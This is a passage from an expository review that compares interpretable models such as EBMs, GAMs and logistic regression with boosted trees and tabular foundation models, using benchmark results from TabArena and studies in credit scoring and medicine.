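The number of candidate features also grows quickly with the number of inputs. PLTR creates 10 single-threshold features and 45 pair features from 10 inputs, and 40 and 780 from 40 inputs. If a dozen remain after the penalty is applied, the formula fits on a card, but the same input may appear in several terms. A reader who wants to know how a rising debt ratio changes the prediction has to find every term that includes it.

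*Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues, 2022) introduced PLTR and tested it on simulated data and four real credit-default datasets. PLTR predicted default significantly more accurately than logistic regression and was competitive with a random forest. But Schwartz and colleagues found that PLTR was less accurate than both XGBoost and an EBM on loans from the American platform Lending Club. With all 87 features, XGBoost (AUC 0.669) and the EBM (0.674) were themselves only slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.665), although the researchers did not tune these models extensively.

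Schwartz and colleagues used a complex model to shorten the list of inputs for a simple one. They trained XGBoost on all the features, ranked them by their contribution to its predictions, and fitted an EBM to the highest-ranked ones. Using more than ten features did not substantially improve the EBM. An EBM with ten features is far easier to read, but XGBoost may not have been necessary for choosing them, since nine of its top ten features were also in the logistic regression's top ten.

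The researchers also found that extra terms can make a model harder to believe. A pair term for loan size and income implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, but the separate curves for loan size and income had the expected directions. Adding nine pair terms improved the F1 score, a measure of how well a classifier identifies defaulters, by at most 0.4%, so the researchers suggested that a lender could leave them out.

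### Interactions found by a foundation model

An EBM usually chooses its pair terms with a fast search called FAST, which looks for pairs that reduce the error left by the single-input curves. FAST considers only pairs, so it cannot find a pattern that involves three inputs at once. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, propose a method called TabDistill that searches a foundation model's predictions instead:

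1. Fit TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, to the data set.
2. For each row, mask different combinations of inputs and observe how TabPFN's prediction changes. An algorithm called SPEX uses a limited number of these queries to find groups of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.
3. Count how often each group appears across the rows and keep the k most frequent groups.
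4. Train an EBM with a curve for every input and an extra term for each selected group.

The EBM trains on the recorded outcomes, so errors in TabPFN's predictions don't affect its training targets, but those errors can still lead to a poor choice of terms.

Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification data sets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten inputs. They compared it with FAST, with rules selected by RuleFit, and with six variants of TabDistill that measure interactions differently. The table shows the average rank of each of the nine methods by mean absolute error on the regression data, where lower is better.

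| Interactions in the EBM | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |

TabDistill's advantage is largest when the EBM can include only one interaction, which is also when the EBM is easiest to read. The advantage shrinks as the EBM gains more interactions, since a longer list is more likely to include the important ones whichever method selects them. On the classification data, FAST had a better average rank by AUC than TabDistill with five and six interactions.

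TabPFN had the best average rank by mean absolute error, 1.63, on the regression data sets from PMLB, a public benchmark collection. An EBM with four interactions from TabDistill came second at 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30, linear regression at 4.33 and a decision tree at 4.78. The comparison did not include an EBM with interactions from FAST, so it does not show how much TabDistill contributed to the EBM's lead over XGBoost. Average ranks also don't measure the size of the differences in error, so TabPFN's lead over the EBM could be trivial or large.

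In a case study on 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, an EBM with ten interactions predicted the price with a mean absolute error of 536.1 when TabDistill chose the interactions, 540.0 with FAST and 545.9 with RuleFit. TabDistill's error was 0.7% lower than FAST's, but its terms were more complicated. FAST's ten terms are all pairs, and a heat map can display each one. TabDistill chose five pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. The group of four combines the car's model, its age, and the seller's latitude and longitude, so an analyst would need a separate map for each combination of model and age to show it. For this data set, most readers would probably accept a 0.7% larger error to avoid such a term.

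Readers may take the selected interactions as facts about the market, so it matters whether the selection is stable. When Jia and colleagues reduced the samples used for selection from 500 to 400, TabDistill kept 75% of its eight interactions, FAST kept 60% and RuleFit kept 51%.

### Language models used only in training

A transparent text classifier can give every word or short phrase a coefficient and add up the coefficients for the phrases in a document. Longer phrases help distinguish "good" from "not very good", but most are rare. In one set of financial news sentences, 91% of three-word phrases appeared only once, which is far too little data to estimate a separate coefficient for each.

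Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) describe a method called Aug-GAM in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*. They first fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, on the prediction task, then pass each phrase through it separately. BERT converts the phrase into a list of 768 numbers, and Aug-GAM learns one weight for each position in the list. A phrase's coefficient is the weighted sum of its numbers. After training, the analyst stores the coefficients in a dictionary and no longer needs BERT.

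The table compares accuracy in per cent on four data sets. The baseline learns each phrase's coefficient separately, and fine-tuned BERT processes the whole text at once.

| Data set | Separate coefficients | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT | Three-word phrases in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0 | 92.8 | 98.0 | 39,597 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 147,426 |
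| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 108,800 |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0 | 89.5 | 93.6 | 201,404 |

Aug-GAM closed between 11% and 60% of the gap to BERT. For a given phrase length, Aug-GAM and the baseline belong to the same model class, since both add up one coefficient per phrase. The language model therefore helped by reducing estimation error, because phrases with similar meanings get similar coefficients. This made longer phrases useful, and Aug-GAM's accuracy rose with phrase length while the baselines' accuracy levelled off or fell. The remaining gap of four to six points probably includes approximation error from patterns that no sum over short phrases can represent, such as a qualification at the end of a sentence. A stronger language model than BERT would probably widen the gap.

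A person can check a single Aug-GAM prediction by adding up the coefficients of the phrases in the text, since a 20-word sentence contains at most 57 phrases of one to three words. But nobody can read a dictionary of 100,000 coefficients from start to finish. Aug-GAM's individual coefficients agree with human judgment more closely than the baseline's, which are learned separately. For words and two-word phrases from film reviews, their rank correlation with human ratings of sentiment was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for the baseline.

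Singh and colleagues also used a language model to improve decision trees. Their Aug-Tree method finds the best phrase for a split, such as "not good", and then uses GPT-3 to generate 100 similar phrases. It drops those that make the split worse and tests whether a text contains any of the rest. This enlarges the class of trees possible with a given number of splits, because one split can cover many synonyms. Human judges rated the match between the original phrases and the additions at 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, so the expanded lists usually still expressed one idea. Aug-Tree was more accurate than ordinary trees, sometimes only slightly, but less accurate than the additive models.

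*J-Miner* (2026) describes a method that produces much shorter rules by imitating a fine-tuned language-model classifier. The method represents a text by yes-or-no concepts (16 in one set of tests) and searches for a logical formula that uses at most five of them. A linear scorecard over the concepts can be used instead. A person can easily read such a formula, but software still has to decide whether each concept is present in the text, and that step may be opaque.

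For two-class tasks, J-Miner chooses the formula that agrees most often with the classifier, but the agreement rate does not determine the formula's accuracy. If the classifier is right in 95% of cases and the formula agrees with it in 90%, the formula's accuracy could be from 85% to 95%. Analysts should therefore test the formula against the true labels before deploying it.

Language models may also help people read a simple model after training. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) shows that language models can describe a GAM's curves, answer questions about them and point out suspicious patterns. This could make an EBM with 40 charts more manageable. The reader can check the description against the charts, which is much harder with a description of a black box.

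### Finding the missing factor by hand

Researchers can also study where a black box beats a simple model, work out what the simple model lacks and add it themselves. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes how she and Drew Fudenberg did this to predict how people play simple games. They started with a model in which each player picks the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. A machine-learning algorithm predicted play more accurately. Fudenberg and Liang examined the games that only the algorithm predicted correctly and saw that players were avoiding risk. They added risk aversion to the simple model, which then matched the algorithm on the existing data and still predicted well in new games.

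Liang reports a similar result for games that people play repeatedly. A standard model of learning improved on a naive prediction by only about 30% as much as the best algorithm did. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita looked at which inputs mattered most to the algorithms and found that players mentally sorted their actions into two groups. Adding variables for whether a player had recently chosen from the same group brought the standard model up to the best algorithm's accuracy.

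These additions make the simple model only slightly harder to read because each has a plain meaning. But people had to recognise the pattern first, and Liang notes that no one has fully automated that step. The approach is less promising when a black box's advantage comes from hundreds of small interactions, since a model that included them all would be too long to read.

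## How large is the accuracy gap on tabular benchmarks?

On TabArena in October 2026, replacing a tuned EBM with tuned boosted trees lowered the error by about 5% on average, and replacing it with the best tabular foundation model lowered it by about 18%. For linear models, the reductions were about 20% and 32%. Several earlier studies reported little or no trade-off. These studies used older black boxes, and some treated small accuracy losses as no loss.

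### What a fair comparison requires

To measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, both it and the black box must be given the same inputs. If a lender's network uses the loan officers' notes and its interpretable scoring system does not, the difference in their errors reflects the information in the notes as well as the type of model.

Both models also need to be tuned with equal effort, which means choosing settings such as the number of trees or the strength of a penalty. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ran each tunable method with its default settings and with 200 random configurations. They took the range of settings for EBMs from their developers. Such neutrality is uncommon, and Billa and colleagues warn that researchers often run comparisons to introduce a new method, which can bias the results in its favour.

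Models should be trained and tested on the same splits of the data, because scores can vary more between splits than between models. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic from records of 712 passengers. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.855 and an EBM without pair terms had 0.857, but each figure varied by about 0.04 between test sets. If both models are scored on the same test sets, much of this variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. TabArena uses 30 splits for data sets with fewer than 2,500 rows and nine for larger ones.

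Comparing the best readable model with the best opaque one also requires a rule for choosing each. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, choose the method with the lowest validation error in each family and then measure its error on separate test data. Choosing on the test data would favour methods that scored well by chance, and would favour the family with more candidates.

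### Win rates and margins

TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess that uses only wins and losses. If method A is rated D points above method B, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning on 64% of data sets, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. A random forest with default settings scores 1,000 by definition.

Elo does not measure the size of a win. Suppose a network has an AUC of 0.781 on every data set and an EBM has 0.780. The network wins every time, so its Elo lead is very large, but few lenders would notice a difference of 0.001 in AUC. The average ranks that Jia and colleagues reported for TabDistill have the same limitation.

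The leaderboard therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which a method's error would have to fall to match the best method on the same data set:

improvability = 100 × (error of the method − lowest error) / error of the method.

The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) for regression and 1 minus the AUC for two-class problems. For problems with more classes, it is the log loss, which penalizes inaccurate predicted probabilities. In the example, the EBM's error is 0.220 and the network's is 0.219, so the EBM's improvability is 0.5%.

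The best method can differ between data sets, so even the leading methods have an improvability above zero. A method's improvability also rises when a stronger competitor joins the leaderboard, even if the method's predictions stay the same. The figures are therefore most useful for comparing two methods in the same snapshot of the leaderboard.

### Studies that found little or no trade-off

The claim that simple models are almost as accurate as complex ones on tabular data is decades old. Robert Holte reported in 1993 that, on most of the data sets he studied, the best single-input rule was as accurate as the rules that most learning systems of the time produced. David Hand concluded in 2006 that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods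 for Machine Learning Models* (2020). Both results predate modern boosted trees and tabular foundation models, so they cannot settle how large the gap is today. But Rudin and her co-authors also wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that most algorithms tend to have similar accuracy on tabular data.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive recent case against the trade-off. The researchers compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 data sets, using extensive tuning and cross-validation that took 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. An earlier study of five GAMs and six traditional models reached the same conclusion, but it is not independent evidence, because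 it was by five of the same six researchers. They summarised that study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

A strict trade-off would mean that a more readable model is always less accurate, so a few GAMs that match or beat a black box are enough to refute it. Interpretable models could still be less accurate on average. The study also predates the present generation of tabular foundation models, since Kruschel and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2024.

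Researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp tested much smaller models on 90 two-class data sets. They compared readable models (decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions, each limited to seven elements) with opaque ones (random forests, neural networks and support vector machines). For each data set, they picked the readable model and the opaque model that performed best on the test data, so luck may have raised both scores.

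INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a summary for managers, says that a readable model could replace an opaque one without sacrificing accuracy on almost 70% of the data sets. But in the study it summarizes, the best opaque model had the higher F1 score on 69% of the data sets. Both statements can be true only if small losses are ignored. Most of the differences were small, but a few were very large, and on a few data sets the readable model was well ahead. The study therefore supports trying a readable model first, but it doesn't show that readable models usually match opaque ones.

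### Differences among readable models

The size of the gap depends on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods with one another on 137 regression and 79 two-class data sets from PMLB, a public benchmark collection. They count sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four of these, including EBMs and decision trees, appear in both groups, so twelve are distinct. The researchers tuned each method and used four-fold cross-validation, which took more than 700,000 training runs in total. They left out synthetic data sets, partly because many came from exact physics equations and would have favoured methods that search for such formulas.

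In regression, the ranking of methods was stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. Properties of a data set, such as how close its relations were to linear, helped predict which method would do best. In classification, the methods' results overlapped heavily, their order changed from one data set to the next, and the same kinds of properties did not help predict the best method. Methods that explicitly search for a sparse form took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". The study can help an analyst choose among interpretable models, but it includes no black-box models, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models instead.

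To give a sense of the gap's size, the table shows Koike's test results for three readable models with default settings, and for Koike's own method, BAM. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

| Data set and measure | Linear or logistic | EBM, curves only | EBM with pair terms | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices, RMSE | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 |
| Bicycle rentals, RMSE | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
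| White wine quality, RMSE | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Titanic survival, AUC | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| Income above a threshold, AUC | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

For bicycle rentals, switching from a linear formula to a separate curve for each input lowers the RMSE by 30%, and adding terms for pairs of inputs halves the remaining RMSE. Koike attributes the large effect of the pair terms to strong interactions between the inputs. A likely example is the hour of the day, which affects demand differently on working days and at weekends. A black box would be much more accurate than a linear model on these data, but a different interpretable model would close most of the gap.

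The differences are much smaller on the three classification problems. This may be partly because AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked, whereas RMSE depends on the size of every error.

Koike also questions whether the most accurate EBMs are readable. Their curves and heat maps can have irregular contours and sharp local jumps that a practitioner can't check against what is known about the subject. The number of charts is also a problem, because the EBM software that Koike used can add five pair terms per input by default. A model with the 13 inputs of the bicycle data could therefore have 13 curves and 65 heat maps.

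BAM is much more restricted. It adds up 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over at most two inputs. On the bicycle data, its RMSE is 66.0, a third higher than the full EBM's but far below that of the EBM without pairs. On house prices it does worse than either EBM. A stricter standard of readability therefore lowers accuracy beyond any gap between EBMs and black boxes.

### The TabArena leaderboard in October 2026

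TabArena is the best source for a direct comparison because it tests linear models, EBMs, boosted trees and foundation models under one protocol. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and data sets with too few rows or serious quality problems. Only 13 of the 196 data sets in one earlier benchmark met their criteria.

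When Erickson and colleagues launched the TabArena benchmark in 2025, they found that boosted trees were still strong contenders, that neural networks had caught up when tuned and ensembled, and that foundation models were best on small data sets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) describes a foundation model that outperformed all other models on TabArena, including tuned and ensembled ones. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 31 October 2026), a report on another new foundation model, reproduces the full leaderboard. It has 99 entries, many of which are default, tuned and ensembled versions of the same method.

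The table shows a selection of methods. Each entry is the tuned and ensembled version, except for the foundation models and the entry marked "default", which use default settings. APLR, another readable method, adds up piecewise-linear terms.

| Method | Elo, all data sets | Improvability, all | Improvability, classification | Improvability, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
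| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| EBM, default | 1,192 | 22.2% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| APLR | 1,185 | 22.3% | 23.8% | 17.9% |
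| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The best EBM entry ranks 58th of 99, and the best linear entry ranks 94th. TabPFN-3 was only 12th by October, five months after Prior Labs' report, so the standard an EBM has to compete against is still rising.

By Elo, CatBoost should beat the EBM on 70% of data sets and LimiX-2 should beat it on 98%. By improvability, the lowest error on a data set is on average 79.4% of the EBM's error and 96.7% of LimiX-2's. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that LimiX-2's error is about 82% of the EBM's. This is approximate because a ratio of averages can differ from the average ratio. The next table gives the same estimate for other pairs.

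| Replacement | Reduction in error, all data sets | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM by CatBoost | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| EBM by LimiX-2 | 18% | 19% | 16% |
| Linear model by CatBoost | 20% | 16% | 32% |
| Linear model by LimiX-2 | 32% | 29% | 38% |

If the EBM has an AUC of 0.850 on a two-class problem, a 4% reduction in error would raise it to 0.856, and a 19% reduction to 0.878. Many organisations would ignore the first gain, but the second could matter a great deal to a lender or a hospital.

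In regression, the effect looks larger in squared error, because a 16% drop in RMSE is a 29% drop in mean squared error. No model can remove noise, so at least 29% of the EBM's mean squared error in such a case is excess error. This excess may include estimation error as well as approximation error.

The regression results are less certain because they come from only 13 data sets. The lower error bar on the EBM's regression rating extends 190 Elo points, which is more than the overall gap between the EBM and CatBoost.

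### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of black box. On TabArena, the EBM has a slightly lower average improvability (lower is better) than a tuned random forest and wins more often. A study whose strongest black box was a random forest could therefore find no accuracy gap. The gap is small with tuned boosted trees and more than three times as large with the foundation models of 2026. The result of Kruschel and colleagues is therefore compatible with the leaderboard, since some interpretable models match some black boxes even though the best black boxes have improved quickly.

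Unequal tuning can reverse a comparison. Tuning and ensembling reduced XGBoost's improvability from 20.8% to 17.8%, but the EBM's only from 22.2% to 20.6%. A tuned and ensembled EBM therefore appears marginally better than default XGBoost, but is clearly worse than tuned and ensembled XGBoost. EBMs lose little at default settings, which is convenient for users but also means that comparisons without careful tuning favour them.

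The models behind the TabArena entries may also be harder to interpret than their names suggest. Even for a default entry, the benchmark trains eight copies of a method such as the EBM on overlapping parts of the training data and combines their predictions. The tuned and ensembled version then takes a weighted combination of several configurations.

How much averaging harms readability depends on the model class. An average of linear formulas is still a linear formula, and an average of GAMs is a GAM whose curves are the averages of the originals, but an average of small trees is not a small tree. Copies of an EBM may include different pairs, so their average can need many more heat maps. In classification, averaging the predicted probabilities of several GAMs does not give exactly a GAM, because each copy passes its sum through an S-shaped curve before the averaging. A lender that insists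 on a single EBM with a short list of pair terms would probably lose somewhat more accuracy than the leaderboard indicates.

TabArena has no entries for small decision trees, rule lists or scoring systems, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using models that a person can work through by hand. The INSEAD comparison comes closer to measuring this because it limits its interpretable models to seven elements, but its opaque models are now out of date. The gap between a seven-element model and a current foundation model would almost certainly be larger than the one it found.

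Simple models have an advantage on small tables, but it shrinks against foundation models, which do not have to learn everything from the user's table. Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models did especially well on small data sets, even without tuning. More than half of TabArena's data sets have fewer than 10,000 rows, so the large gap between EBMs and foundation models is not confined to large data sets. The benchmark excludes tables with fewer than 500 training rows, where the gap could be different.

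A benchmark keeps each data set fixed, so it also does not measure the gains that Rudin attributes to correcting the data after inspecting a model.

### Predicting the gap for a new data set

The reduction in error can vary widely between data sets even when it averages 5% or 18%. On TabArena, the best linear entry has almost the same Elo as the best k-nearest neighbours entry (988 against 993), but its improvability is higher (33.8% against 29.4%). The two win about equally often, but the linear model tends to be further behind the best method.

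Cheng and colleagues also report results for BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 data sets, including some where the test cases come from later dates or from groups absent from the training data. The benchmark has no EBM entry. The best linear entry has an average rank of 31.0 among 41 methods and a harmonic mean rank, which gives much more weight to top places, of 18.5. The best random forest entry has an average rank of 29.2 and a harmonic mean rank of 23.2. Linear models therefore rank near the top on some data sets and near the bottom on many others, so requiring one can reduce accuracy by almost nothing or by a large amount.

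In the INSEAD comparison, the accuracy gap tended to be larger when a straight boundary separated the two classes poorly. The researchers did not test whether this pattern could predict the gap on new data sets.

Herre and colleagues ran such a test for other pairs of model families on TabArena, using hundreds of measurable properties of the data sets. When they compared foundation models with older methods, only one property, how unevenly information is spread across the inputs, was reliably associated with the gap. Using it to predict the winner on a data set left out of the analysis was no better than always picking the family that won more often. They caution that 51 data sets may be too few to reveal stable patterns. Most models they compared are opaque, so the gap between readable and opaque models might still be easier to predict.

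At present, the reliable way to measure the gap is to train an interpretable model and an unrestricted one on the same splits. This now takes less work, because a foundation model with default settings gives a strong estimate of the accuracy an unrestricted model can reach. A lender can compare its scoring system with that estimate and decide whether the difference in accuracy justifies using a less readable model.

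## How large is the gap in medicine, lending, criminal justice and social prediction?

In careful comparisons in these fields, the AUC of the best readable model is often within about 0.01 of the best black box's. On some hospital problems, though, boosted trees beat logistic regression by about 0.06. Many of the larger gaps in the literature come from comparing a new model with an old risk score, or from giving the two models different data.

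### Ten models for one heart-attack survey

The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System is a yearly telephone survey of American adults. Researchers have used it to build many models that screen for heart disease, and they tend to report an AUC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, investigated where that figure comes from. They trained ten kinds of model to predict whether a person had ever had a heart attack, using the answers of 442,067 respondents from 2022, of whom 5.7% reported one. They trained each model on 60% of the respondents, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 88,413, repeating this with five random splits.

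Target leakage occurs when a model's inputs include consequences of the outcome it predicts. Two of the 39 inputs in the survey data are of this kind. One records a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and the other a chest scan, which doctors often order after a heart attack. A screening programme looks for people with undiagnosed heart disease, so it could not rely on either input. The table shows the AUC of seven of the models with and without these two inputs.

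| Model | All 39 inputs | Without the two leaking inputs | 15 self-reported inputs | Following year's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 | 0.8378 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 | 0.8395 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8178 | 0.8373 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 | 0.8400 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 | 0.8410 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 | 0.8373 |
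| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 | 0.8411 |

For the last column, the researchers applied the 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023, using the 34 inputs that both surveys collected.

Removing the two leaking inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. That difference grew from 0.0028 to 0.0045 after the removal, although the abstract describes the models as "collapsing" into the 0.0045 band. Leakage therefore raised all the scores by about the same amount and did not hide or create a gap between model classes. It would create one in a study that gave the leaking inputs only to the black box.

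Data preparation also mattered more than model class. Many studies of this survey add synthetic heart-attack cases to the training data because real ones are rare. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried this, the AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.809.

Measured as 1 minus the AUC, TabICL's error was 0.6% lower than the EBM's and 2.2% lower than logistic regression's. On TabArena, the corresponding reductions for the best foundation model on classification problems were about 19% and 29%. Part of the difference may be because both foundation models in the audit date from 2025. TabPFN v2 also used samples of only 10,000 rows at a time. The audit does not show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform on the survey.

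### How to show that a simple model is no worse

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally accurate and measures the evidence against that assumption. If the result is not significant, the models may be equally accurate, or the sample may be too small to reveal the difference.

*Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compared models using data from 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881, XGBoost 0.885 and a random forest 0.870, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But with so few patients, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.031, about twice the observed range. The researchers warn that their result is not evidence that the models perform equally well.

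A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the simple model is worse by at least some margin, which the researchers fix in advance, and it requires the data to rule this out. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose a margin of 0.005 in AUC. For a single comparison at the 5% level, the EBM passes if

(AUC of the EBM − AUC of the other model) − 1.645 × standard error > −0.005.

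The AUC difference between the EBM and CatBoost is −0.0009, so the standard error must be below 0.0025. The researchers calculated the standard error with DeLong's method, which accounts for both models scoring the same people. If two models rank people similarly, their AUCs rise and fall together from sample to sample, so the difference between them varies little. The EBM's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models and 0.83 with those of the foundation models.

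The EBM passed against all nine other models on every set of inputs, after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also tested for equivalence, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference between two models to lie between −0.005 and 0.005. Without the two leaking inputs, only the comparison with TabPFN v2 failed this test. The EBM was ahead by 0.0042, with an interval from 0.0031 to 0.0053, so its lead may have exceeded 0.005.

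The margin is slightly wider than the range of the ten AUCs, so with enough data even the worst model would pass the test against the best. The test therefore supports the claim that no model class has a large advantage on this survey, but a hospital that cares about a difference of 0.002 would need a narrower margin.

Both models also detected heart attacks at different rates in women and men, a weakness that the AUC does not measure. At a threshold chosen to detect 85% of heart attacks overall, the EBM detected 75.4% of those among women and 89.0% of those among men. Averaged over the five splits, the gap was 12.8 percentage points for the EBM and 12.7 for XGBoost. The researchers reduced the EBM's gap to 1.0 point by removing the terms that involve sex and adjusting the baseline for each group. This edit is easier to inspect than setting a separate threshold for each sex, but the result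 was not clearly fairer, since separate thresholds reduced the gap to 1.3 points for the EBM and 1.1 for XGBoost.

The researchers also used the EBM to test LIME, a popular post hoc explanation method, because they could calculate the EBM's true ranking of inputs from its curves. On average, LIME's ten most important inputs included only about six of the true top ten.

The survey is a limited test of medical prediction because respondents report past heart attacks. It omits people who died from one, and identifying who has had a heart attack differs from predicting who will have one next year. Some leakage probably remains, since a heart attack can also change how recently a person last saw a doctor.

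### What reviews of clinical models find

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 clinical studies published in 2016 and 2017, which contained 282 usable comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs.

The reviewers checked each comparison for five possible sources of bias, such as testing the models on data already used for tuning or giving the two models different inputs. They rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias only if it was clearly free of all five. In 68% of the studies, the testing procedure was biased or described too vaguely to judge.

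The review averages differences in the logit of the AUC, log[AUC/(1 − AUC)], which stretches the scale near 1. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34, roughly the difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, that interval corresponds to an average AUC for machine learning between 0.77 and 0.83. This is good evidence against a large average advantage, but it is much less precise than the audit.

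The review also did not strictly compare readable models with black boxes, because it counted single decision trees as machine learning. These trees did worse than the other methods and lowered the machine-learning average. But only seven of the 71 studies clearly checked whether logistic regression needed nonlinear terms. The neural networks were small, mostly with one hidden layer, and foundation models for tables did not yet exist.

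Newer reviews reach different conclusions, largely because they use different comparators. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* pools 14 studies and gives an average AUC of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning, a difference that is not significant. The gaps tend to be larger when the comparator is an established risk score:

- Zaka, Mutahar and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*, reviewed predictions for patients whose narrowed heart arteries doctors had widened. Machine learning had an AUC of 0.89 for death, against 0.86 for traditional methods, and 0.80 against 0.78 for major bleeding. For a combined measure of serious cardiac events, the figures were 0.83 and 0.71.
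- *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* gives 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for conventional scores in predicting death after the same procedure in heart-attack patients.
- Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, found an average advantage of 0.09 for machine learning in detecting blocked heart arteries, based on 12 studies with 89,143 patients.

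These gaps overstate the accuracy cost of using an interpretable model. Established scores often use few inputs and were developed on other populations, whereas the new models are trained on data much like the test data. Guo and colleagues classify logistic regression as machine learning, and it is the best performer in two of their 12 studies. Like Zaka and colleagues, they took the best machine-learning model from each study, which favours models that did well by chance. Zaka and colleagues judged every study in their review to be at high risk of bias.

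*Advancing a machine learning-based decision support tool for pre-hospital assessment of dyspnoea* compared three predictors for ambulance patients with breathlessness. The existing triage scores had an AUC of 0.71, a newly fitted logistic regression 0.79 and boosted trees 0.80. The boosted trees therefore gained 0.09 over the existing scores, but 0.08 of that came from fitting a new model and only 0.01 from using a less interpretable class.

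### Hospital problems with a clear gap

The warning score eCART estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary hospital ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Its second version used logistic regression. Churpek, Carey and colleagues replaced it with boosted trees that use 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results and recent trends (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). They trained the new version on about 900,000 admissions and tested both versions on 1.8 million admissions to 21 other hospitals. The AUC was 0.834 for the boosted trees and 0.775 for the logistic score.

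At the moderate-risk thresholds, the new score flagged 51.8% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, compared with 37.4% for the old one. The new score's alarms were also correct slightly more often (9.0% compared with 8.2%).

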